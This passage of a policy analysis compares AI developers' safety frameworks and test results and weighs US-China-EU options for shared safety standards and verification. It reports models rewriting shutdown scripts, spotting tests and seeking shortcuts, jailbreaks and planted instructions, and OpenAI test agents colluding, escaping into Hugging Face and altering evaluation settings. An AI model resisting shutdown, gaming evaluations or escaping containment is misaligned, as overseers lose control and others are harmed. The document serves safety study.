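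DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Outside experts join only when necessary. DeepSeek keeps its safety testers separate from the staff who manage releases, but product managers still sit on the body that approves releases. The company has set no numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of L3 models. 刘晓洁 doubts whether such safety promises will hold when they conflict with commercial interests, and the policy is too new for anyone to know.

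### Holding back weights and hacking skills

Other Chinese developers have taken precautions without publishing a full safety framework. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios put the delay at two weeks. By then Zhipu's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical by the company's own count. Two weeks gives defenders time to patch the worst of these flaws, but many organisations take longer to install a patch.

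Moonshot announced on 24 October that it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. This kind of safeguard is part of the model itself, so it remains in place when others download the weights, although someone with enough computing power could train the abilities back in. The model was still far from harmless, since it did about as well as Mythos 5 in the British tests.

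ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had 382 million active users in June. On 13 October the company's research team, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness, which Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* describes as the first at a Chinese frontier laboratory. The department absorbed an existing responsible AI team, and its duties include safety tests, monitoring and stopping models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its head reports to the head of Seed. ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department can delay a launch or demand more tests, which 郑嘉意's *字节Seed单设安全部门* identifies as the main open question. The company was recruiting ten researchers for the department, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

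TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) had described another new department in August, on the same level as Seed. Having two departments suggests that ByteDance takes safety more seriously than it did, but it could also make it unclear which one has final authority.

### Mistral

Mistral does not appear to be ahead of the Chinese companies on safety, despite its commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral, Zhipu, xAI and the main American developers promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice. But by June 2026 neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published a full framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also says that Mistral's leaders play down frontier risks and that its models do badly on safety benchmarks.

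Mistral may have done more safety work than it has published. Signatories with the riskiest models send their full frameworks to the AI Office, so European officials could have read a document that the institute's reviewers never saw. Unpublished work is a weaker explanation for the poor benchmark results.

### Grading the companies

The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of the companies' practices. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey. The final scores are averages of the experts' grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

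| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C− | F |
| Zhipu | 0.88 (D−) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
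| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, and no company did well on it.

The index measures what companies disclose and promise better than what they do in private. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese respondent. The index does not cover Moonshot or ByteDance, and because evidence collection ended on 3 June, it also omits DeepSeek's policy and most of the year's staged releases.

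The institute's campaign against superintelligence also affects the index, which considers whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement on the subject. Another of the 37 indicators is whether the company took part in the institute's own survey. A careful company could lose marks on both, but two indicators can't explain a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic and Mistral. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, is a professor in Beijing who founded an AI safety institute there, and the others all work in North America or Britain.

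### Testing the models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models rather than reviewing developers' policies. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the platform began by tracking 15 developers from several countries, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An index can rise because models become more capable, because their safeguards weaken, or both, so the increase doesn't by itself show that companies have become less careful.

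Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examines one model much more closely. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but the two sides agreed on the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails and compared it with an earlier DeepSeek version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In tests of whether a DeepSeek model would resist shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them, according to 范怡臻 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*. Attackers who adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

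The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best models in every area. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a real target alone. It beat human baselines on some biology tasks. The model often recognised that it was being tested and looked for shortcuts, so its behaviour outside tests might be better or worse.

Concordia AI has several roles that would ideally belong to different organisations. It co-wrote the framework that DeepSeek's policy cites, runs the monitor and takes fees from a company it assesses. An evaluator may hope for more work even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. But the 40 per cent figure was unfavourable, and another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier ones but could still disable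 software meant to shut it down (Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026)). Concordia AI reported that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank had also found that most coding models lack sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

In September 2025 the American testing centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad and restricts chip sales to China, so it has an interest in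 results that reflect badly on DeepSeek, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

British tests support the same conclusion, and Britain has no leading developer to protect. In July 2026, its AI Security Institute found that testers could overcome DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals on hacking tasks simply by asking again a few times. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian security think tank ASPI, reports the result and attributes the weakness partly to a shortage of computing power. A joint American and British evaluation judged Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models of about six months earlier, according to Lawfare. That evaluation measured ability, so defenders can use it to estimate how soon they will face a dangerous open model, but not to judge how careful Moonshot was in making Kimi K3.

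### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index of July 2026. That same month, it lost control of a test of its agents' hacking ability, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers and changed the evaluation's settings.

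OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce internal documents, which might show how closely it followed its own rules.

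The accident showed that a developer can correctly assess a model's hacking ability and still fail to contain it if the test environment has a way out. The index had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticises discussion that month for focusing on who was winning the AI race and by how much.

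OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, and METR could investigate it. Chinese developers have no general duty to report what their unreleased models do, so the absence of similar reports about their agents does not show that they have better control. The shutdown tests also give little reason to think that those unreleased models would behave better.

### Law, money or open weights?

National law doesn't explain most of the differences, because companies in the same country have very different scores. The five American companies in the index average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. But Anthropic and xAI, which must obey the same federal and Californian rules, are 2.01 points apart. Mistral came last, although the European Union has the strictest law. The Commission could not yet impose fines when the institute collected its evidence, so the law may still change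 this.

Law seems to affect what companies put in their written safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. DeepSeek's policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four risk areas nearly match the four that the European code makes compulsory, although DeepSeek hasn't signed the code. China's registration requirement creates no similar pressure to plan for dangerous abilities.

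Differences in resources explain less about developers' safety practices than the companies suggest. Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies, scored 0.87, while the much smaller Zhipu scored 0.88. xAI did worse than both, although it can afford some of the world's largest computing centres. Chinese developers blame a shortage of chips for their limited testing, but some safety practices, such as writing down who may stop a launch, take hardly any computing power.

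Publishing a model's weights has the clearest effect on what users can do with it. Concordia AI's shutdown test compared the same model, from the same developer under the same law, with and without guardrails, and the rate of tampering more than tripled without them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the less protected version. Open-weight models also did worst in a new tracker of how models behave as agents (Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

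Publishing weights doesn't make a developer careless. DeepSeek now has to test its models without guardrails because it publishes their weights, whereas a company with a closed model might never check how its model would behave if stolen. Outsiders can also examine an open model without asking permission, so some of the bad results for open models probably reflect that more people can look for problems.

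The evidence therefore suggests that whether a company has a serious safety framework depends mostly on its leaders, with some pressure from the law. How well its safeguards resist attacks depends heavily on a separate factor, whether the model's weights are public.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would test open and closed models both with and without guardrails, which requires the cooperation of companies with closed models. Testers who run DeepSeek's downloaded weights but reach Claude through Anthropic's own service are comparing an unprotected model with a protected one. Tests with guardrails would show the danger to the public today, and tests without them would show the danger if the weights were stolen or released.

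The tests would also have to use models from the same month, because hacking ability now changes a lot within a few months. Testers would need equal time and skill for each model, and should work in both Chinese and English, since safeguards often depend on the language of a request. They would have to check whether a model had detected that it was being tested. Ideally, the testers would come from several countries, take no money from the companies and not report to a trade department.

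Comparing practices inside the companies requires a different method. Outsiders would have to read unpublished frameworks and see how testing affected launch dates. They would also have to count accidents the same way everywhere, because otherwise a company that reports every accident would look worse than one that reports none.

The most useful test of a company's safety practices is whether it followed its own rules when doing so was expensive. OpenAI's pause after the rating of Astra is one example, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to examine the rest of OpenAI's record more closely. DeepSeek's first test will be its next model, because the new policy requires the published description of each release to list the risks staff evaluated and the reasons for publishing it.

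## Can rival powers share safety standards?

No treaty sets safety standards for frontier models, and none of the three powers is likely to adopt another's whole system. Some standards could still spread. Companies might follow European law everywhere because one set of procedures is cheaper than two. Testers in different countries might settle on common methods. Governments might also negotiate, as the United States and China began to do in 2026.

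### Does European law spread through the market?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Bradford expects this only under five conditions:

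- the market is too large for companies to give up;
- the regulator has the staff and powers to enforce its rules;
- its rules are stricter than those of other countries;
- the rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and not to something that can, such as capital;
- companies can't easily treat that market separately from the rest.

Bradford calls the Brussels effect de facto when companies change what they do abroad, and de jure when foreign governments copy the EU law. Companies that already comply sometimes lobby their own governments to copy it, so that domestic rivals bear the same costs.

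The AI Act meets the conditions on strictness and consumers, but its enforcement is less certain because the AI Office is small. Developers can also leave the European market more easily than it appears, because a developer short of chips can sell the same computing capacity to customers elsewhere.

Companies can confine some of the Act's duties to Europe more easily than others. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of it to spread beyond Europe, especially where a company would have to split its product early in development to make a separate European version. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary hacking model, removes some virology papers from the training data to satisfy the AI Office. It won't train a second version for Americans with the papers included, because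 that would double the cost. Testing the model and protecting its weights also benefit every market. But the developer can see which country a customer is in, so it can easily limit stricter refusals or a later launch to Europe.

The leading American developers each publish one safety framework for all their markets, as this reasoning predicts. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the Act was law, and California's deadline came within months of Europe's, so the Act can't fully explain the practice. DeepSeek has borrowed European vocabulary, which suggests that the law has influence beyond the companies that signed the Code of Practice, though vocabulary is easy to copy.

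Companies have also delayed European launches. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after talks with Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple withheld AI features from European phones in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Both delays came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so they are evidence that companies can treat Europe separately, but not that the Act makes them do so.

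Developers of open-weight models can exclude Europe in their licences without changing the models themselves. In September 2024 Meta refused European companies and individuals a licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Europeans can still download such weights, so these licences shield developers from European law more than they reduce any risk the models pose to Europeans.

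The EU's data protection law had mixed results abroad. In 2018 Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which took them out of the law's reach. The AI Act will probably affect how American companies test and document closed models much more than when they launch them, and it will probably have very little effect on Chinese open-weight models.

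### How testers compare methods

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes run the same tests on the same model in different countries and compare the results. In a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, they learned that seemingly minor differences in method could change a model's score.

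Suppose institutes in two countries give the same model, Heron, the same 100 hacking tasks, and Heron has a 10 per cent chance of completing each task on any attempt. One institute allows a single attempt per task and reports a score of about 10. The other allows ten attempts and, if they are independent, reports a score of about 65 (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If both governments treat 50 as the danger level, one will call Heron safe and the other will call it dangerous. The governments could agree on the number of attempts without signing a treaty or revealing secrets.

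Later exercises covered several languages and the behaviour of agents. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as the American centre had done with its own, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The American and British institutes have cooperated most closely. They jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026.

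In September 2026, though, the American government asked developers to let its agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. This was understandable, since officials would want to know first if a model can find flaws in American government networks, and each extra group of testers adds to the risk of a leak.

How much Britain loses depends on the timetable. If Heron's developer gives American officials the full 30 days that Trump's order allows and then immediately releases the model to its partners, British testers get no time before that release. They would do better if both governments tested at the same time. The request also puts the American civilian centre ahead of Britain's much better funded institute, though the NSA has far greater resources than either. A developer could refuse, but the June controls on Anthropic's models would make it hesitate. Read literally,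 those controls required even British officials to have a licence before they could use the models.

The network has made tests easier to compare, but no member has to act on another's results. Washington is unlikely to give Chinese testers early access to an American model if it wants even its closest ally to wait.

### Recognising tests without sharing laws

Governments can keep different laws and still accept each other's tests, an arrangement called mutual recognition. The EU and the United States already do this for inspections of medicine factories. Each checked how well the other's inspectors worked, and by July 2019 the American regulator had recognized the inspectors of every EU country. A factory in Ireland, for example, no longer needed routine inspections by both sides.

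A laboratory that both sides trusted would test whether Heron, an AI system, could help someone make a biological weapon. Washington, Brussels and Beijing would all accept the result, then decide separately how to respond. Europe might require stronger safeguards, the United States might limit the first customers, and China might refuse registration for an unrelated reason.

Graylin and colleagues report that speakers at a session of the Shanghai conference in July argued for this approach by drawing on private international law, the rules that courts use when a dispute involves more than one country. Under these rules, a court can recognise a foreign marriage without adopting that country's marriage law. Several Chinese contacts also told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency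 (IAEA).

Rival powers can recognise each other's safety tests only where both want to measure the same thing. China's registration tests mostly check what a chatbot says, including about the Communist Party, and no Western government would accept a pass as proof that a model was safe. The United States and China both worry about hacking, but the American benchmark for it is classified, and each government suspects the other of attacking its networks.

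Biological, nuclear and radiological weapons are a better place to start. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither the American nor the Chinese government wants knowledge of how to build them to spread to third parties. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have used a top-secret facility to test Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The American testers can't show Chinese officials the questions, but they could discuss how to run such a test, such as how to recruit experts and how long to let them try.

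### The precedent of 1972

Rivals can also agree on what counts as an accident. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required both navies to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, use agreed signals and warn of dangerous exercises. Officers reported incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them. The agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet or require either side to trust the other's intentions.

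The proposal in Shanghai was for common categories of AI incident, a standard reporting form, and thresholds for how urgently to respond. Even Western governments don't share such standards with each other, since the European code and California's law differ on which incidents companies must report and how soon.

The comparison with ships is limited because both navies could see a collision, whereas a government may not know that a foreign model has entered one of its networks. A navy also commands its own ships, but neither the American nor the Chinese government controls everyone who downloads an open-weight model. Reporting an incident may mean admitting that a secret model exists, or that someone has broken into an important network. The easiest incidents to share would be those in which a model harmed both countries, or escaped in a way the other side would soon notice.

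### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president. Asia Society attributes this to the American side's reliance on general diplomats and White House officials instead of institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

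Trump and Xi returned to the issue in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society noted that Washington had not issued a matching statement.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). The two sides left chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks (凤凰网).

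On 24 September, before he met Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with the notification system that Trump's own Treasury Secretary was proposing. Two days after the post, the governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also established a regular dialogue, which was to meet again by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

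On 18 September, just before these talks, CNN reported that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found that its conclusion was unsupported. The Pentagon refused to comment on CNN's report. 王智远 (2026) suggests in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* that the story led to the incident channel. The dates make this possible, but neither government has linked the two, and Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk about AI.

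Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

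Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These promises differ because a drone that chooses its own target makes a military decision but might not start a major action. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

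Three summits have produced a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel, and a promise about military AI. None of the announced results requires a developer to do anything. They still go further than the Geneva talks, because both presidents have endorsed them repeatedly and testing before release is on the American agenda. China's public summary of the dialogue mentions only risks and benefits in general.

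### Who would answer the phone?

Two days before the Shenzhen summit, public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel, which incidents it would cover, or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

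Communication channels between the United States and China have failed before when they were needed. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government can easily protest by closing a channel that only senior politicians can use, but engineers or duty officers who spoke every week might keep talking.

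Suppose Heron escapes from a test in California and enters the network of a power company in Guangdong. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American computers and need to know quickly whether it is deliberate. The American testing centre could probably explain Heron's behaviour, but it can't order the developer to shut the model down. The NSA has more authority, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency is a natural choice for early talks with China. Bessent leads the dialogue and is close to the president, but his small staff has little experience testing models.

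China has the same difficulty. The Cyberspace Administration can give companies orders but mainly knows about content, while the research institutes that test for dangerous abilities can't give orders. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". No agency in either country can both test a frontier model and decide what happens to it, so an agreement between presidents may produce nothing that officials can carry out.

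This may explain slow progress better than mistrust alone does, but each government could fix much of it without the other's consent. For example, Washington could give the testing centre a permanent director and authority to speak for the government on technical questions, and Beijing could name one institute as its counterpart. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce several limited arrangements instead of a single treaty. They would start with hacking and biological weapons and might later cover AI that improves itself.

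Placing the talks under trade officials has given the talks the presidents' attention but also exposes them to disputes over tariffs, rare earths and chips. In November, Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the summit. The meeting still went ahead, so the arrangement is at least a little more resilient than it appears.

### The UN and the organisation in Shanghai

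Most countries take no part in talks between the rival powers. The United Nations invited all its members to a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the first such meeting. Ten days later, 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Graylin and colleagues, its reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

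The two bodies offer poorer countries much the same things. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, and WAICO's programme also covers training and access to computing. Neither body can require developers to test their models. In more than 1,500 submissions to the UN dialogue, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised building their own capacity. A government whose hospitals can't afford AI may reasonably worry more about access than about models that only a few foreign companies can build.

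China's foreign ministry says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua), yet WAICO is independent of the UN. Western skeptics think Beijing wants to write standards there before the UN agrees on anything binding. A more charitable view is that WAICO will simply deliver help that the UN also wants to provide, and Guterres attended the signing. Graylin thinks the skeptics are right about China's intentions but that WAICO's actual work fits the charitable view. He recommends that Western countries seek observer status and join WAICO's technical work on evaluation, because staying away would let China set the agenda unopposed.

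The American government has been hostile to UN involvement. In September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A day later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules. Pakistan's representative warned that measures "pursued in the name of safety" must not become a way to deny countries technology. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Roytburg adds that heavy testing requirements would be easiest for a few rich companies to meet. A UN standard that ignored these objections would probably not win enough votes.

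### What inspectors could check

Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with promises everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to check that others were keeping them. Some checks are possible without handing over a model or its training methods.

| Claim | Possible check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A country has declared all its largest data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales | Smaller training runs inside ordinary data centres |
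| A chip is where its owner says it is | Timing its reply to a trusted computer | What the chip is calculating |
| A training run stayed within an agreed limit | Records saved by the chips during training | Runs on chips that don't keep such records |
| The model on sale is the one that testers examined | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Later changes to tools, filters or instructions |
| A model passed an agreed test | A sealed computer that reports only the result | Abilities that the model hides |

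Large data centres are the easiest to detect. One with 100,000 advanced chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, uses 140 megawatts, as much electricity as a small city. But about 3,200 chips using 4.5 megawatts could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, if each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Inspectors looking for big power lines would miss that training run.

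Timing a chip's reply to a trusted computer can limit where the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Singapore therefore can't reply to a computer in Texas fast enough to appear to be nearby. The method needs a secure identity inside the chip, and it doesn't cover chips made by Huawei unless China agrees to include them.

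Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how inspectors could check the training of AI models. The chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights for inspectors to examine later. The developer would keep records to prove which training run had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Developers want to protect the weights more than any other secret, so the inspection would have to take place on equipment that both sides trusted.

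Nuclear inspectors have tackled a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could examine a sealed container of weapons plutonium and show only a red or green light, without revealing the weapon's design. The countries never put it into regular use, but the principle suits AI tests. Heron would answer the questions on a sealed machine, and foreign officials would see only whether it had passed. They would later confirm that the developer was selling the same model by checking its fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file of weights. Changing even one weight would change the number, and nobody could work out the weights from it.

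Open-weight models reduce the need for inspection agreements between rivals. American and British testers examined Kimi K3 without one, while Chinese testers can reach closed American models only through the developers' own services, if at all. China's best released models are therefore easier for a rival to check for dangerous abilities than America's.

Other promises are almost impossible to verify. An inspector can confirm that one copy of a model exists but not that nobody has made another. Governments also can't prove that their researchers haven't found a better training method, which might be a few pages of mathematics. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is hard to check too, because a log can show that an officer approved an attack but not whether the officer thought about it or accepted the computer's advice in two seconds. Agreements about large training runs and the abilities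 of released models are therefore much easier to enforce than agreements about secret research or how a war is conducted.

### Why each side doubts the other

American sceptics say China gives up little by making its offers. Chinese contacts told Graylin that their most common request was for Washington to remove companies from its blacklists, which would give those companies real benefits in return for goodwill. Joint work on "safety" could also lend respectability to China's censorship rules, which use the same word. Sceptics can also point to 2015, when Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets through hacking. Three years later, a senior NSA official said China was breaking the promise.

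Chinese sceptics doubt that Washington will keep its word for long. The Geneva talks ended when the administration that had started them left office. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which China had also signed, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Chinese officials may also be unsure what American policy is, since Trump has dismissed new guardrails and endorsed minimum ones within two months. Graylin concedes that the United States lacks a political coalition that could sustain a technical agreement.

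Both complaints are largely justified, but they apply more strongly to some agreements than to others. A company benefits as soon as it is removed from a blacklist, while a promise of future restraint may never be kept. Graylin suggests a conditional trial removal that Washington could reverse. A common list of incident categories or a shared set of tests needs even less trust, because each country could still benefit from using them if the other later withdrew. Graylin argues that an arrangement should be judged by whether it improves on the present and gives each side something new to check, even if Beijing gives up nothing.

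Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks the United States and China could begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. There, they could name the people who will run the incident channel and list a few events that each government must report, such as a model escaping a test and entering a computer in the other country.
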